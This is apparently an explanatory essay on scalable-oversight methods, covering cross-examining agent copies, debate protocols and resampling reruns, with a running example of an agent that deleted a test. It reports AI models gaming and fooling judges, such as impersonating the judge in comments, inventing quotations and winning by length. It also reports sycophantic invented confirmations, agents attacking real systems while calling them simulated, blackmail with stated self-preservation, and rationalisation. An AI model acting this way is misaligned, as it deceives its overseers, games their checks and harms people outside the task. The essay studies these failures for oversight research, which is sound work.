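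A reviewer can cross-examine an agent that deleted a test and called it "obsolete". If the agent meant that the service no longer behaves as the test expects, the old behaviour should be gone from the code. If it meant that another test covers the same behaviour, that test should exist. An agent that sees what the reviewer has found can choose whichever meaning fits. The reviewer should therefore restore the session to the point just after the agent called the test obsolete, ask what it meant, and only then check the code.

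The earlier copy can still be vague, and it may guess from the question what the reviewer suspects. Its answer is also only a new sample. If ten copies split evenly between the two meanings, the text available to them probably doesn't settle which one was intended.

### How much agreement among copies is worth

Police question witnesses separately because people who invent a story independently are unlikely to invent the same details. Suppose three isolated copies of the agent each have to make up the document in which they read about the bank's cap, and choose among four equally likely ones. The probability that all three name the same document is

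4 × (1/4)³ = 1/16, or about 6%.

But models have favourite answers. If each copy picks one particular document with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1, the probability becomes

0.7³ + 3 × 0.1³ = 0.346, or about 35%.

The copies agree without having communicated, because the same weights and the same text make the same answer most likely for each. Three human witnesses might each favour a different answer just as strongly. They would then all give the same answer with probability 3 × (0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1) + 0.1³ = 0.022, or about 2%.

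Suppose that copies with a real record of the document would always agree. Agreement is then 16 times as likely with a real record as with invention if the four documents are equally likely, but only about 3 times as likely if the copies share a favourite. For the human witnesses with different favourites, it would be about 45 times as likely.

A reviewer won't know the 0.7, but can estimate it by giving the code change to copies that never saw the session. If seven out of ten of these also name the bank's integration guide, then the guide is the model's usual guess, and agreement among the copies that did see the session is much weaker evidence. Asking more copies doesn't solve the problem when the model strongly favours one guess. If each copy has a 0.99 chance of inventing the same answer, ten copies will all give it about 90% of the time.

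For checking facts about the world, asking a different model is better than asking the same one again. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. The reviewer could therefore ask another model whether banks cap retries. But that model has no information about why the agent typed "3" beyond what the transcript contains.

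For questions of intent, disagreement is more informative than agreement. If one copy says that the bank's cap decided the limit, another says server load, and a third says customer complaints, the text they share contains no settled reason, and the original agent may never have had one. The reviewer shouldn't rely on any of the three answers. If the copies agree, they may be reading a true record, repeating a false one, or making the same guess.

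### Questions that supply the answer

Cross-examination relies heavily on leading questions, which are risky with a model that tends to agree with whoever is asking. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, a 2026 paper, gives the example of Llama 4 Maverick, which was asked where The Hague is and accepted the wrong suggestion of Douglas County, writing that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska. It claimed this sort of independent knowledge in 15.2% of the answers in which it followed a suggestion, or about 9% after correction, far more often than the other models. A reviewer who asks "You deleted the test because it kept timing out, didn't you?" may get an invented yes with an invented detail to support it.

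Models also resist questions when they shouldn't. GPT-3.5 repeated its lies when questioned, and Mythos 5 withdrew an admission after a second question. Whether a model changes its answer under pressure is therefore poor evidence of whether its first answer was true.

It is safer to begin with an open question, such as what happened to the test, and to put each leading question to a separate copy of the model so that one suggestion can't affect the answer to another. The reviewer can also measure how readily the model agrees by suggesting something false. If nine out of ten copies agree that the test was deleted because of a timeout, but eight out of ten other copies agree that it was deleted because of a made-up memo from the finance department, the nine agreements are almost no evidence that the timeout was the reason.

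## Does debate help a reviewer judge work beyond their ability?

A cross-examiner has to think of the right questions, and a reviewer who knows little about payments may never think of the one that would expose a mistake in the agent's code. In debate, a second model looks for the mistake, and the reviewer only has to decide which model is right.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method as a way to train models on tasks that are too hard for people to judge directly. In its simplest form it works like this:

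1. Two models receive the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A judge reads the exchange and picks the model that gave the most useful true information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training reinforces whatever won.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two models debating where the judge should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of the passport or the service. Each model answers the last objection rather than listing everything relevant to the two places, and a model that switches to Hawaii loses. A debate is therefore one path through a huge tree of possible arguments. If both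 models always choose their strongest reply, that path ends with the same winner as a search of the whole tree would.

### The hope that lies are easy to refute

Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting, but they are hopeful because a false claim about something large has to be false somewhere in its details, and the opponent can choose where to look.

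Suppose a model claims there are 78,600 primes below a million, about a hundred too many. The judge can't count them. The opponent asks the model for the count in each half of the range. If the two counts add up to the false total, at least one of them is false too, and the opponent points to it. The model then has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, a single number remains, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

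Irving and colleagues generalised this into a theorem of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. Their judge is a program limited to polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one model can give this judge a proof, the judge can settle any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. If two models debate in front of it, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

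The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake about the small question at the end. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, and they worry that a human judge may hold on to a false belief whatever the opposing debater says.

They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it recognised 59.4% of the digits. When an honest player and a lying player took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4% if it didn't. Neither player could lie about the colour of a pixel, which helped the honest player in a way that real arguments often don't.

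### A flaw that neither side can find

In their 2020 post *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests in which people played both the debaters and the judge, mostly on physics questions. They found fixes for several dishonest tactics. For example, questioning an earlier copy of a debater can expose a shift in the meaning of a word. But they found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments.

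Suppose a model defends the payment change with an argument of 100 steps, one of which is wrong. Many similar systems have failed, so its opponent is rightly confident that the conclusion is false, but neither model can identify the wrong step. The opponent can only assign each step a 1% chance of being wrong. A judge who checks one random step has a 1% chance of finding the error, and needs to check 50 steps for an even chance.

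The judge can't just side with the opponent, because a dishonest opponent could claim that a sound argument contains a mistake. Whether a long argument is sound or flawed, one debater defends it, the other insists there is a mistake somewhere, and nearly every spot check finds nothing wrong.

Prime numbers provide a clean example. A fast test can show that a large number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who says the number is prime can pick some value X, then claim that the number has no factor below X and none above it. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without making progress on finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this case would fool a judge for long, since the honest and dishonest arguments look so different. In their physics debates, they could not find such a difference.

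They also give a recipe for building obfuscated arguments. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and about as likely to be true as false if its answer is wrong. It asserts the claim, argues that the answer follows from it, and then repeats the process to support the new claim. After many rounds, it either is defending something true or has collected enough false premises to make a false answer easy to defend, without needing to know which premises are false.

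Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would probably find a flaw. The argument must be short, or so robust that only many flaws together could overturn it. They believe many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

### Guessing how likely each step is to fail

*AI safety via debate* assumed unlimited computing power on both sides. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) removed this assumption with rules that let the honest side win with limited computation, but the rules require the debater to write out the entire argument in a form people can judge. For a code change, this would mean documentation that answers every plausible objection in advance.

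*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving the opponent an easier task. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to state how likely each smaller claim is to be true, without finding the flaw. The prover must then choose one of these claims and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right about the direction, it gains reward in proportion to the estimator's error, and if it is wrong, it loses reward by the same rule. The debate continues inside the chosen claim until what remains is small enough for a person to judge.

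A simplified version with a single round shows why this helps. The estimator gives each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being true. The prover picks a step and says that 99% is too low. If one unknown step is false, the prover is right 99 times out of 100 and gains 0.01 each time, but loses 0.99 the other time:

99 × 0.01 − 1 × 0.99 = 0

A flawed argument gains nothing on average, while an argument whose steps are all true gains 0.01 every time. Because this advantage is small, the method needs a further assumption, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability.

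An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. It is ρ-stable if the chance that the conclusion changes is never more than ρ × ε, where ε is the highest chance that any one of the smaller claims is wrong. In a chain of 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to certainty that the chain fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a review of medical studies, two thirds of which favour a drug. There ρ is only 4, since a few bad studies wouldn't change the majority. The reward the method guarantees an honest prover shrinks quickly as ρ rises.

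The prover must also be able to answer every smaller claim it makes, and the person who judges the last one must get it right. The estimator needs somewhat more computing power than the prover, and its workload grows exponentially with the number of claims in a round, so a real debate would split the 100 steps over several rounds. An honest prover may lose with a correct argument that isn't stable, but an estimator can still defeat a false argument. For the payment service, an honest model would therefore need enough overlapping tests that its case holds even if some of them prove little.

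All of this is mathematics. The first version of the main theorem defined stability using the wrong kind of probability, and a July 2026 revision corrected the error.

### What a lone advocate does to a judge

Researchers usually test whether debate helps by comparing it with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge, in some versions, can question it. The judge in consultancy is in a similar position to a reviewer who has only the agent's own defence of its work.

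A reviewer who hears only one advocate can be badly misled. Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse (2024), in *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception*, asked models whether given answers to exam questions were correct, then showed them explanations that argued for the opposite of the truth. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from nearly 70% to 20%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The models are old, and the stronger ones were somewhat harder to mislead.

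Early debate experiments gave mixed results, as summarised in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, Parrish and others found that one or two rounds of debate didn't help people answer questions about long texts they couldn't read in full. In 2023, Michael and others found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters had the text and the judge did not. Khan and others reported a similar benefit in 2024 with language models as debaters, again hiding the text from the judge. The same year, Kenton and others also tested judges who could see everything the debaters saw. These judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered the question alone.

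When the judge lacks the text, a debater can help just by quoting the right passage. A code reviewer, by contrast, can usually see the whole change but can't tell whether it is right.

### One critique may be enough

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether debate helps a weaker model give more accurate reward labels, the verdicts that determine which answers training reinforces. One model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. In the debate condition, a critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution. In the consultancy condition, there was no critic. The weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was correct. The proposer always defended its own answer, so no model had to argue for an assigned position.

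The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Elasky and colleagues scored the judge by averaging its F1 score for recognising correct solutions and its F1 score for recognising incorrect ones, so a judge that approved everything would score badly. The last column shows how many points debate added compared with consultancy:

| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from debate |
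|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 (may be chance) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 (may be chance) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

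In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many correct ones as before. In these pairings, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairings, the critic had no such advantage, and its presence seemed to make the judge put in less effort. gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but in 16–31% under debate, where it summarised what the debaters had said and chose between them.

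This explanation is based on five pairings, so it remains a plausible hypothesis, which is how Elasky and colleagues present it. Two of their other findings affect how much work a review takes. The whole gain came from the critic's first statement, and removing the later replies left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the pairings where debate helped. On the programming tasks, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same gain.

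The reviewer of the payment service could therefore skip the back-and-forth, ask a different model for one critique of the change, and check each objection. The company would be sensible to try this first on old changes whose faults it already knows, to see whether the critic finds anything the reviewers miss.

### Training with a critic

Elasky and colleagues tested verdicts on finished answers, whereas Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a training method. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

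In the comparison run, the model earned its reward by convincing the judge alone. It soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

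In the debate run, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was whatever the solver failed to win. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the run without a critic, and mostly stayed there. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The two-point gain is small. The stability matters more because on real tasks where nobody knows the right answers, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they can't stop training there.

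The critic, however, learned to concede rarely and to nitpick the wording of problems, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, because it was rewarded only for objections. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, which impressed the judge. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer, and they think debate training probably leads to fooling the judge unless developers restrict the players. When they weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge believed them. Letting the solver reply helped with this weaker judge but had made no difference with the normal one.

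Kenton and colleagues report that a concurrent study by Wells and others, which used easier problems, also found that accuracy rose under debate training, but that in that study the critic's exploitation of the judge got worse. A company that uses a trained critic for code review should expect it to object to good changes as well as bad ones.

### People gained more than weaker models

Carro and colleagues compared human judges with models on the same debates. They wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three turns of up to 100 words. The judges gave their opinion before and after reading the debate. The five experiments included 507 people, about half of whom began with a false general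 belief about the topic.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% (may be chance) |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% (may be chance) |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The human result is encouraging, but it is weaker than it looks because the debate group started below 50% accuracy. Its members would have improved even if the debate had only made them doubt their false beliefs and guess. The consultancy group started at about 50%, so it could not have improved this way. A third group, whose members read a debate and then discussed it together, rose from 52.0% to 63.0%. This makes guessing a less likely explanation, though the increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The most accurate method for people was a vote weighted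 by each person's confidence, which reached 65.3%.

Carro and colleagues also gave some model judges a false belief in their instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 kept the belief, and its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after the debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro revised the belief more often, and its accuracy rose from 4% to 20%. The instructions told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so a model that kept the false belief may only have been following the first instruction.

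Adding more judges of the same kind did not help. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a copy that alone held the right view abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a copy that alone held the wrong view corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In more varied panels, a judge alone in the wrong was more likely to change its view than one alone in the right. So a company that wants several models to judge a debate should choose different ones, just as it shouldn't count agreement among copies as independent evidence.

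### Letting the debaters change their minds

In a normal debate, both sides must keep defending their answers even after one of them has been refuted. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed this rule in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Their two models share the goal of finding the right answer. In each turn, they look for the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends. Each model then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model gives the final answer.

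Jiang and colleagues used 620 difficult exam questions on which two strong models had disagreed and one of them was right. Averaged over three sets of questions, two pairs of models and two weak judges, the results were:

| What the judge had | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| A collaborative discussion | 62.1% |

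The collaborative method beat debate by 12.9 percentage points on average and in 10 of 12 comparisons. But debate was a weak baseline. Exactly one of the two debaters was right, so a judge choosing at random would have scored 50%, and on average these judges did no better than that after the debates.

The judges also contributed little to the success of the collaborative method. The models agreed in about 98% of cases, and the judge almost always accepted their answer. In roughly a third of all cases, the models agreed on the wrong answer even though one of them had started with the right one. The stronger model in each pair was right about 64.6% of the time before any discussion, so a reviewer who knew which model was stronger would have done slightly better by accepting its initial answer.

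Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to be honest, and say that neither method protects against a model that isn't. The collaborative version may help a reviewer get a better answer from two models, but it is a poor way to check them because it removes the disagreement that would have alerted the reviewer.

### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the conflict comes from the choice of comparison. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, debate was almost 30 points better than no help and almost 8 points worse than separate arguments from the same two models. A researcher could report either figure as the effect of debate. Consultancy can also be an easy baseline to beat, because the judge is bound to do badly if experimenters make the consultant defend a false answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues avoided this by letting the proposer defend its own answer.

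Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 already had most of the facts, so they had little to gain, whereas Khan's judges could not have known what was in a hidden text.

A judge can make better use of evidence that it can verify. In the digit experiment, players couldn't fake pixels, and Irving and colleagues say that, in general, debate works only if the material revealed to the judge can't be a lie. When this condition isn't met, the judge can be shown invented quotations, as in the study by Kenton and colleagues. A text search would catch these, as it would in reports on long transcripts.

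The effect of the ability gap is less clear. In the 2024 experiments led by Kenton, debate could lower accuracy both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when it was the same model, which suggests that a moderate gap is best. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate than with the collaborative method, while the weakest did about 6 points worse. But people benefited from debate in the study by Carro and colleagues, even though the gap was presumably largest for them. Results from Elasky and colleagues may explain these differences. Qwen3-4B was further behind its debater in solving problems than Qwen3.5-35B was, but only Qwen3.5-35B benefited. The gap that matters seems to be how much better the critic is than the judge at spotting wrong answers, which a company can measure on its own work.

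None of the 2026 experiments involved a large code change, and most used tasks with a single right answer that software could check. Whether debate helps with open-ended judgements remains unknown.

### Debating the retry limit

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe how a debate about code might narrow, and their example fits the payment service well. A critic says the new limit will cause valid payments to fail because the first attempt counts as one of the three. The model defending the change replies that the payment library counts only repeats, and cites the documentation. The critic answers that the documentation describes a newer version than the one the company runs. The reviewer now has to look up a version number, which takes a minute and requires no knowledge of payments.

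A debate like this can settle whether the change is safe. It can also bring up alternatives, such as longer waits between attempts, and show what the deleted test protected. It can therefore replace the part of an author interview that concerns whether the choice is justified. The reviewer doesn't need the agent that wrote the code, since any capable model can defend it.

For the same reason, the debate gives no evidence of why the agent chose three. The model defending the change looks for the argument most likely to win, and the bank's cap is a better argument than a test that kept timing out. Barnes and Christiano point out that even an honest debater may need to give an argument that differs from the reasoning behind its belief, because the judge wouldn't accept the shortcuts and intuitions it used.

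The reviewer could instead have two models debate why the agent deleted the test. One would argue that it did so because the test was obsolete, and the other that it wanted to get rid of a failure. If the transcript survives, this may be worthwhile, because the opponents will search a long record for the lines that matter and attack each other's readings of them. But they can't add anything to the record. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin is never revealed. Without the transcript, the agent's reason is hidden in the same way, and the winner will be whichever story sounds more like something an agent would do.

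Irving and colleagues recommend that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. In a debate about why the agent deleted the test, a reviewer should therefore allow a third answer, that the evidence doesn't show the reason. A debater who defends this answer wins unless the opponent can point to a line in the record that shows the reason.

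## Can rerunning the model take the place of asking it?

Rerunning the agent can produce new evidence about why it deleted a test, whereas two models debating the question can argue only about the existing record. A reviewer who has the original weights, the complete text and a copy of the files can return the agent to the moment before the deletion, change something it had read, and see whether it still deletes the test as often. Researchers call this resampling. The result can't be distorted by a false explanation from the model, because the reviewer doesn't need one.

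### Changing one fact

Suppose the log shows that the test timed out twice before the agent removed it, and the reviewer suspects that this was the reason. The reviewer can check it like this:

1. Cut the transcript just before the agent decided what to do about the test.
2. Make a copy that differs in one fact, such as a log in which the test passes.
3. Run the agent 100 times from each version, with the same number of steps.
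4. Count the runs in which it deletes the test.

The effect of the timeouts is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(deletion | original) − P(deletion | edited)

If the agent deletes the test in 45 of 100 runs from the original and 30 of 100 from the edited copy, the estimated effect is 15 percentage points. The 95% interval is

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55/100 + 0.30 × 0.70/100),

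or roughly 2 to 28 points. The timeouts probably made the deletion more likely, but they may have mattered a great deal or hardly at all. With 400 runs of each version and the same rates, the interval would shrink to about 8 to 22 points. A reviewer who tries many edits should also expect false alarms. Among 20 edits that make no difference, the chance that at least one appears to have an effect is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), so it is worth repeating a promising result with new runs.

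Even a well-measured effect leaves it uncertain what caused the deletion in the actual run. In the example, the agent deletes the test in 45 of 100 runs with timeouts and 30 of 100 without. If timeouts never prevent a deletion, they account for only 15 of the 45, so the chance that they made the difference in the actual run is one in three. Resampling can establish the cause in a single run only when removing the suspected cause almost eliminates the behavior.

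Rerunning the unedited version also shows how typical the original run was. The internal research model that Anthropic investigated eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped attacking it. Anyone reading that transcript would think the model stops once it sees that it has the wrong target. But when the researchers reran it from that point for up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of runs. If every ten actions brought a new 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 actions to have a 50% chance of stopping. If a run that fails to stop once tends to keep failing, it might never stop. The researchers don't know which is closer to the truth.

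### Evidence that changed the words but not the actions

Throughout its attack, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated. To test whether this belief explained its actions, Anthropic reran the model from two early points. At action 58, it was still exploring what it could reach, and at action 67, it was about to commit to planting a harmful package in a public software repository. The researchers changed the preceding results to include signs of either a real system or a fake one, such as genuine or false security certificates, and let the model continue for five turns.

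At action 67, signs of a real system raised how often the model wrote that its target might be real, from about 11% of runs to 88%. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs whether the signs pointed to a real system, pointed to a fake one or were absent. At action 58, the signs made no clear difference to its actions either. In one run, the model wrote that it might be looking at the real package index or a very complete simulation, and added "proceeding regardless".

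If the model had attacked because it thought everything was simulated, doubts about the simulation should have made it attack less. They didn't, so its stated belief can't have had much effect on whether it attacked. Asking the model would hardly have revealed this. When the researchers asked it after these runs whether it might be affecting real people or systems, it acknowledged the possibility in 10% of its answers after unedited runs and 17% after runs with added signs of a real system, a difference that could be due to chance.

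When the researchers added one line to a result, stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Whether the system was real therefore affected what the model did, but only once it was told so unambiguously. This finding is more specific than the model's own explanation, that it attacked because nothing was real, or the opposite explanation, that this made no difference.

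Another edit revealed a cause that the model's story about a simulation leaves out. The researchers inserted a message that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many of the model's own turns came between the message and the harmful action:

| Turns after the reminder | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

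Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth. The model's recent activity seems to keep it going even against a plain instruction. The size of the effect is less certain, because in the edited transcripts the model reads the reminder and carries on for up to three turns. Few natural runs would reach that state, since the model usually stops right after reading the reminder. A history of ignoring the instruction may itself encourage the model to keep ignoring it.

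Järviniemi and colleagues also found that adding facts changed what Mythos 5 said about an attack but didn't stop the attack. The model continued every time, but the samples were small, so it might sometimes stop. A model that stopped in one run out of ten would still continue in all 25 runs about 7% of the time (0.9²⁵).

### Edits that support the model's account

Resampling doesn't always contradict the model. Claude Opus 4.7 had said that its target was a real company and that it was authorised to attack it. If that was an accurate account, evidence that the company was real should have made no difference, while evidence that access was forbidden should have stopped it. The results fit this well. The table also shows what happened when Anthropic made changes just before the research model's decision to back off:

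| Model | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | Accessed the company's system in 69% of runs |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record of a business several years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner forbidding access | 23%, nearly always only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a user message forbidding access | 0% |
| Research model | Nothing | Backed off in 5.5% of runs |
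| Research model | Made the company look fictitious | 0% |
| Research model | Started its reasoning with "this is simulated" | 0% |
| Research model | Started its reasoning with a neutral sentence | 14% |
| Research model | Started its reasoning with "this is real" | 100% |

The wording of the inserted sentences is paraphrased here.

The most useful edit for preventing a repeat was to the instructions. The research model's assigned target had shut down, so it could not finish its task. When the researchers told it that it could end a broken task without penalty, it gave up in every run within four turns of discovering the problem. Part of the cause was therefore that the model had no permitted way to stop, which the people who write the instructions can fix. If a reviewer asks the payment agent why it deleted a test, the agent is unlikely to answer that nobody had told it what to do with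 a test it couldn't repair. Rerunning it with that instruction added could show whether the omission mattered.

### Rerunning a single thought

A reviewer can change individual sentences in a model's chain of thought as well as facts in the transcript, and researchers began applying the method this way in 2025. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions to ten difficult mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter model. They compared reruns from just before and just after each sentence, as Du and colleagues later did, with 100 runs on each side. A rerun from before a sentence often produces the same thought in different words, which would hide the sentence's effect, so they kept only those reruns in which the replacement sentence had a different meaning.

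Sentences that set out a plan or went back on an earlier step mattered most. Calculations mattered less, although they look like the substance of the work. In the older test, which cuts the reasoning off early, calculations shift the answer most. The two results are compatible because the model may need the result of a sum to answer, but will do that sum in nearly every run once it has chosen a plan. Similarly, if the payment agent writes "I'll get the tests passing first", that sentence may have determined that the test would be deleted, long before the line that deletes it.

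Resampling takes a lot of computation. An average solution had 144 sentences, so a complete analysis takes about 14,400 continuations. Bogdan and colleagues also tried preventing later text from drawing on a given sentence and measuring how the model's predictions changed, which requires far fewer runs. The results correlated only weakly with those from resampling (0.20 on average), so this method can't simply replace resampling.

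*Thought Branches*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used resampling to test stated motives. In an invented scenario, four models blackmailed a man over an affair. Their reasoning included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which seem to explain the blackmail. Deleting such a sentence once isn't a fair test, because the model may express the idea again a few lines later. The researchers therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared.

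Statements of self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and the models blackmailed almost as often without them. The effect was between 0.001 and 0.003 on a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For a choice between two outcomes, moving from 50% to 53% gives about 0.002. Sentences where the models planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The result shows that the written statements of self-preservation contributed almost nothing. *Thought Branches* concludes that self-preservation itself did not meaningfully drive the blackmail. That may go too far, because removing the statements leaves the rest of the scenario in place, and a model could act on a motive without writing it down.

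Many influences never appear in the text. To study one, the researchers took chains of thought in which a model had adopted a professor's suggested wrong answer without mentioning the professor. They copied the opening sentences into a new session that contained the question but no suggestion, and let the model finish. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model reached the suggested answer, usually with no sudden jump. The suggestion had apparently influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when the suggestion was present. A manager's remark that three attempts should be enough could influence the payment agent in the same way, in which case no single sentence would be responsible.

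The same approach can help uncover bias in decisions about people. The researchers had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a job applicant. They kept the CV the same but varied the name to suggest a man or a woman, and a Black or a white applicant. Resampling showed which remarks changed the decision. For example, calling the applicant overqualified made an interview less likely. The researchers could then compare how often the model made each kind of remark under different names, even though it almost never mentioned the name as a reason.

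### Reading the activations

Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5 privately doubted its claims about a simulation. It used two tools that interpret the model's activations.

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in a paragraph of ordinary English. Like any autoencoder, it learns to compress its input and then rebuild it, but here the compressed form is text. The template lens works with single words. Researchers average the activations that come just before a word such as "perhaps" across a large body of text, then measure how closely the model's activations resemble that average. A close match suggests that the model is in a state that usually leads to "perhaps", even if it writes something else.

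In 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated. In 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real, although the model's nearby text did not. The template lens found traces of words like "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The model may therefore have had doubts that it did not write down.

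There are other explanations. When the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page for Stripe, the payment company, the autoencoder's description was that a real Stripe page had loaded. "Real" might reflect a belief that the page was not simulated, or it might only mean that the page had loaded without an error message. Autoencoder descriptions can also contain made-up details, and the template lens gives only scores for single words, which are hard to interpret without context.

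The evidence for deliberate rationalisation is weaker still. The autoencoder repeatedly indicated it in 103 of 2,430 follow-up answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, with descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". But as Anthropic points out, the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, so the description may only summarise the text. For the research model, the signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which it said it wouldn't attack a real target and then carried on with its task. The signal did not appear reliably in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. This comparison doesn't rule out that the descriptions only summarise the text, because a model that has decided to stop isn't arguing for continuing.

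### When a rerun misleads

A rerun is informative only if the agent treats the edited transcript as it would have treated a genuine one, and handwritten edits often fail this test. *Thought Branches* inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt, and found that they had little effect. The effects were much larger when the researchers instead let the model continue many times and picked a sentence with the same meaning from what it wrote. For some of these sentences, blackmail stopped altogether. If the same holds for other tasks, experiments that insert artificial text into a model's chain of thought may understate how much the model relies on that reasoning.

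Järviniemi and colleagues partly avoided the problem by putting new facts into the compaction summary, where a model would normally find information from earlier in the session. They also checked that the facts they combined did not conflict. Even so, when they added an instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 identified in its reasoning that some statements in the summary contradicted each other.

Simulated results can also reveal to a model that it is in an experiment. In a related set of simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other models in less than 10%. For the payment service, a reviewer can avoid most of this problem by restoring the actual code and running the actual tests.

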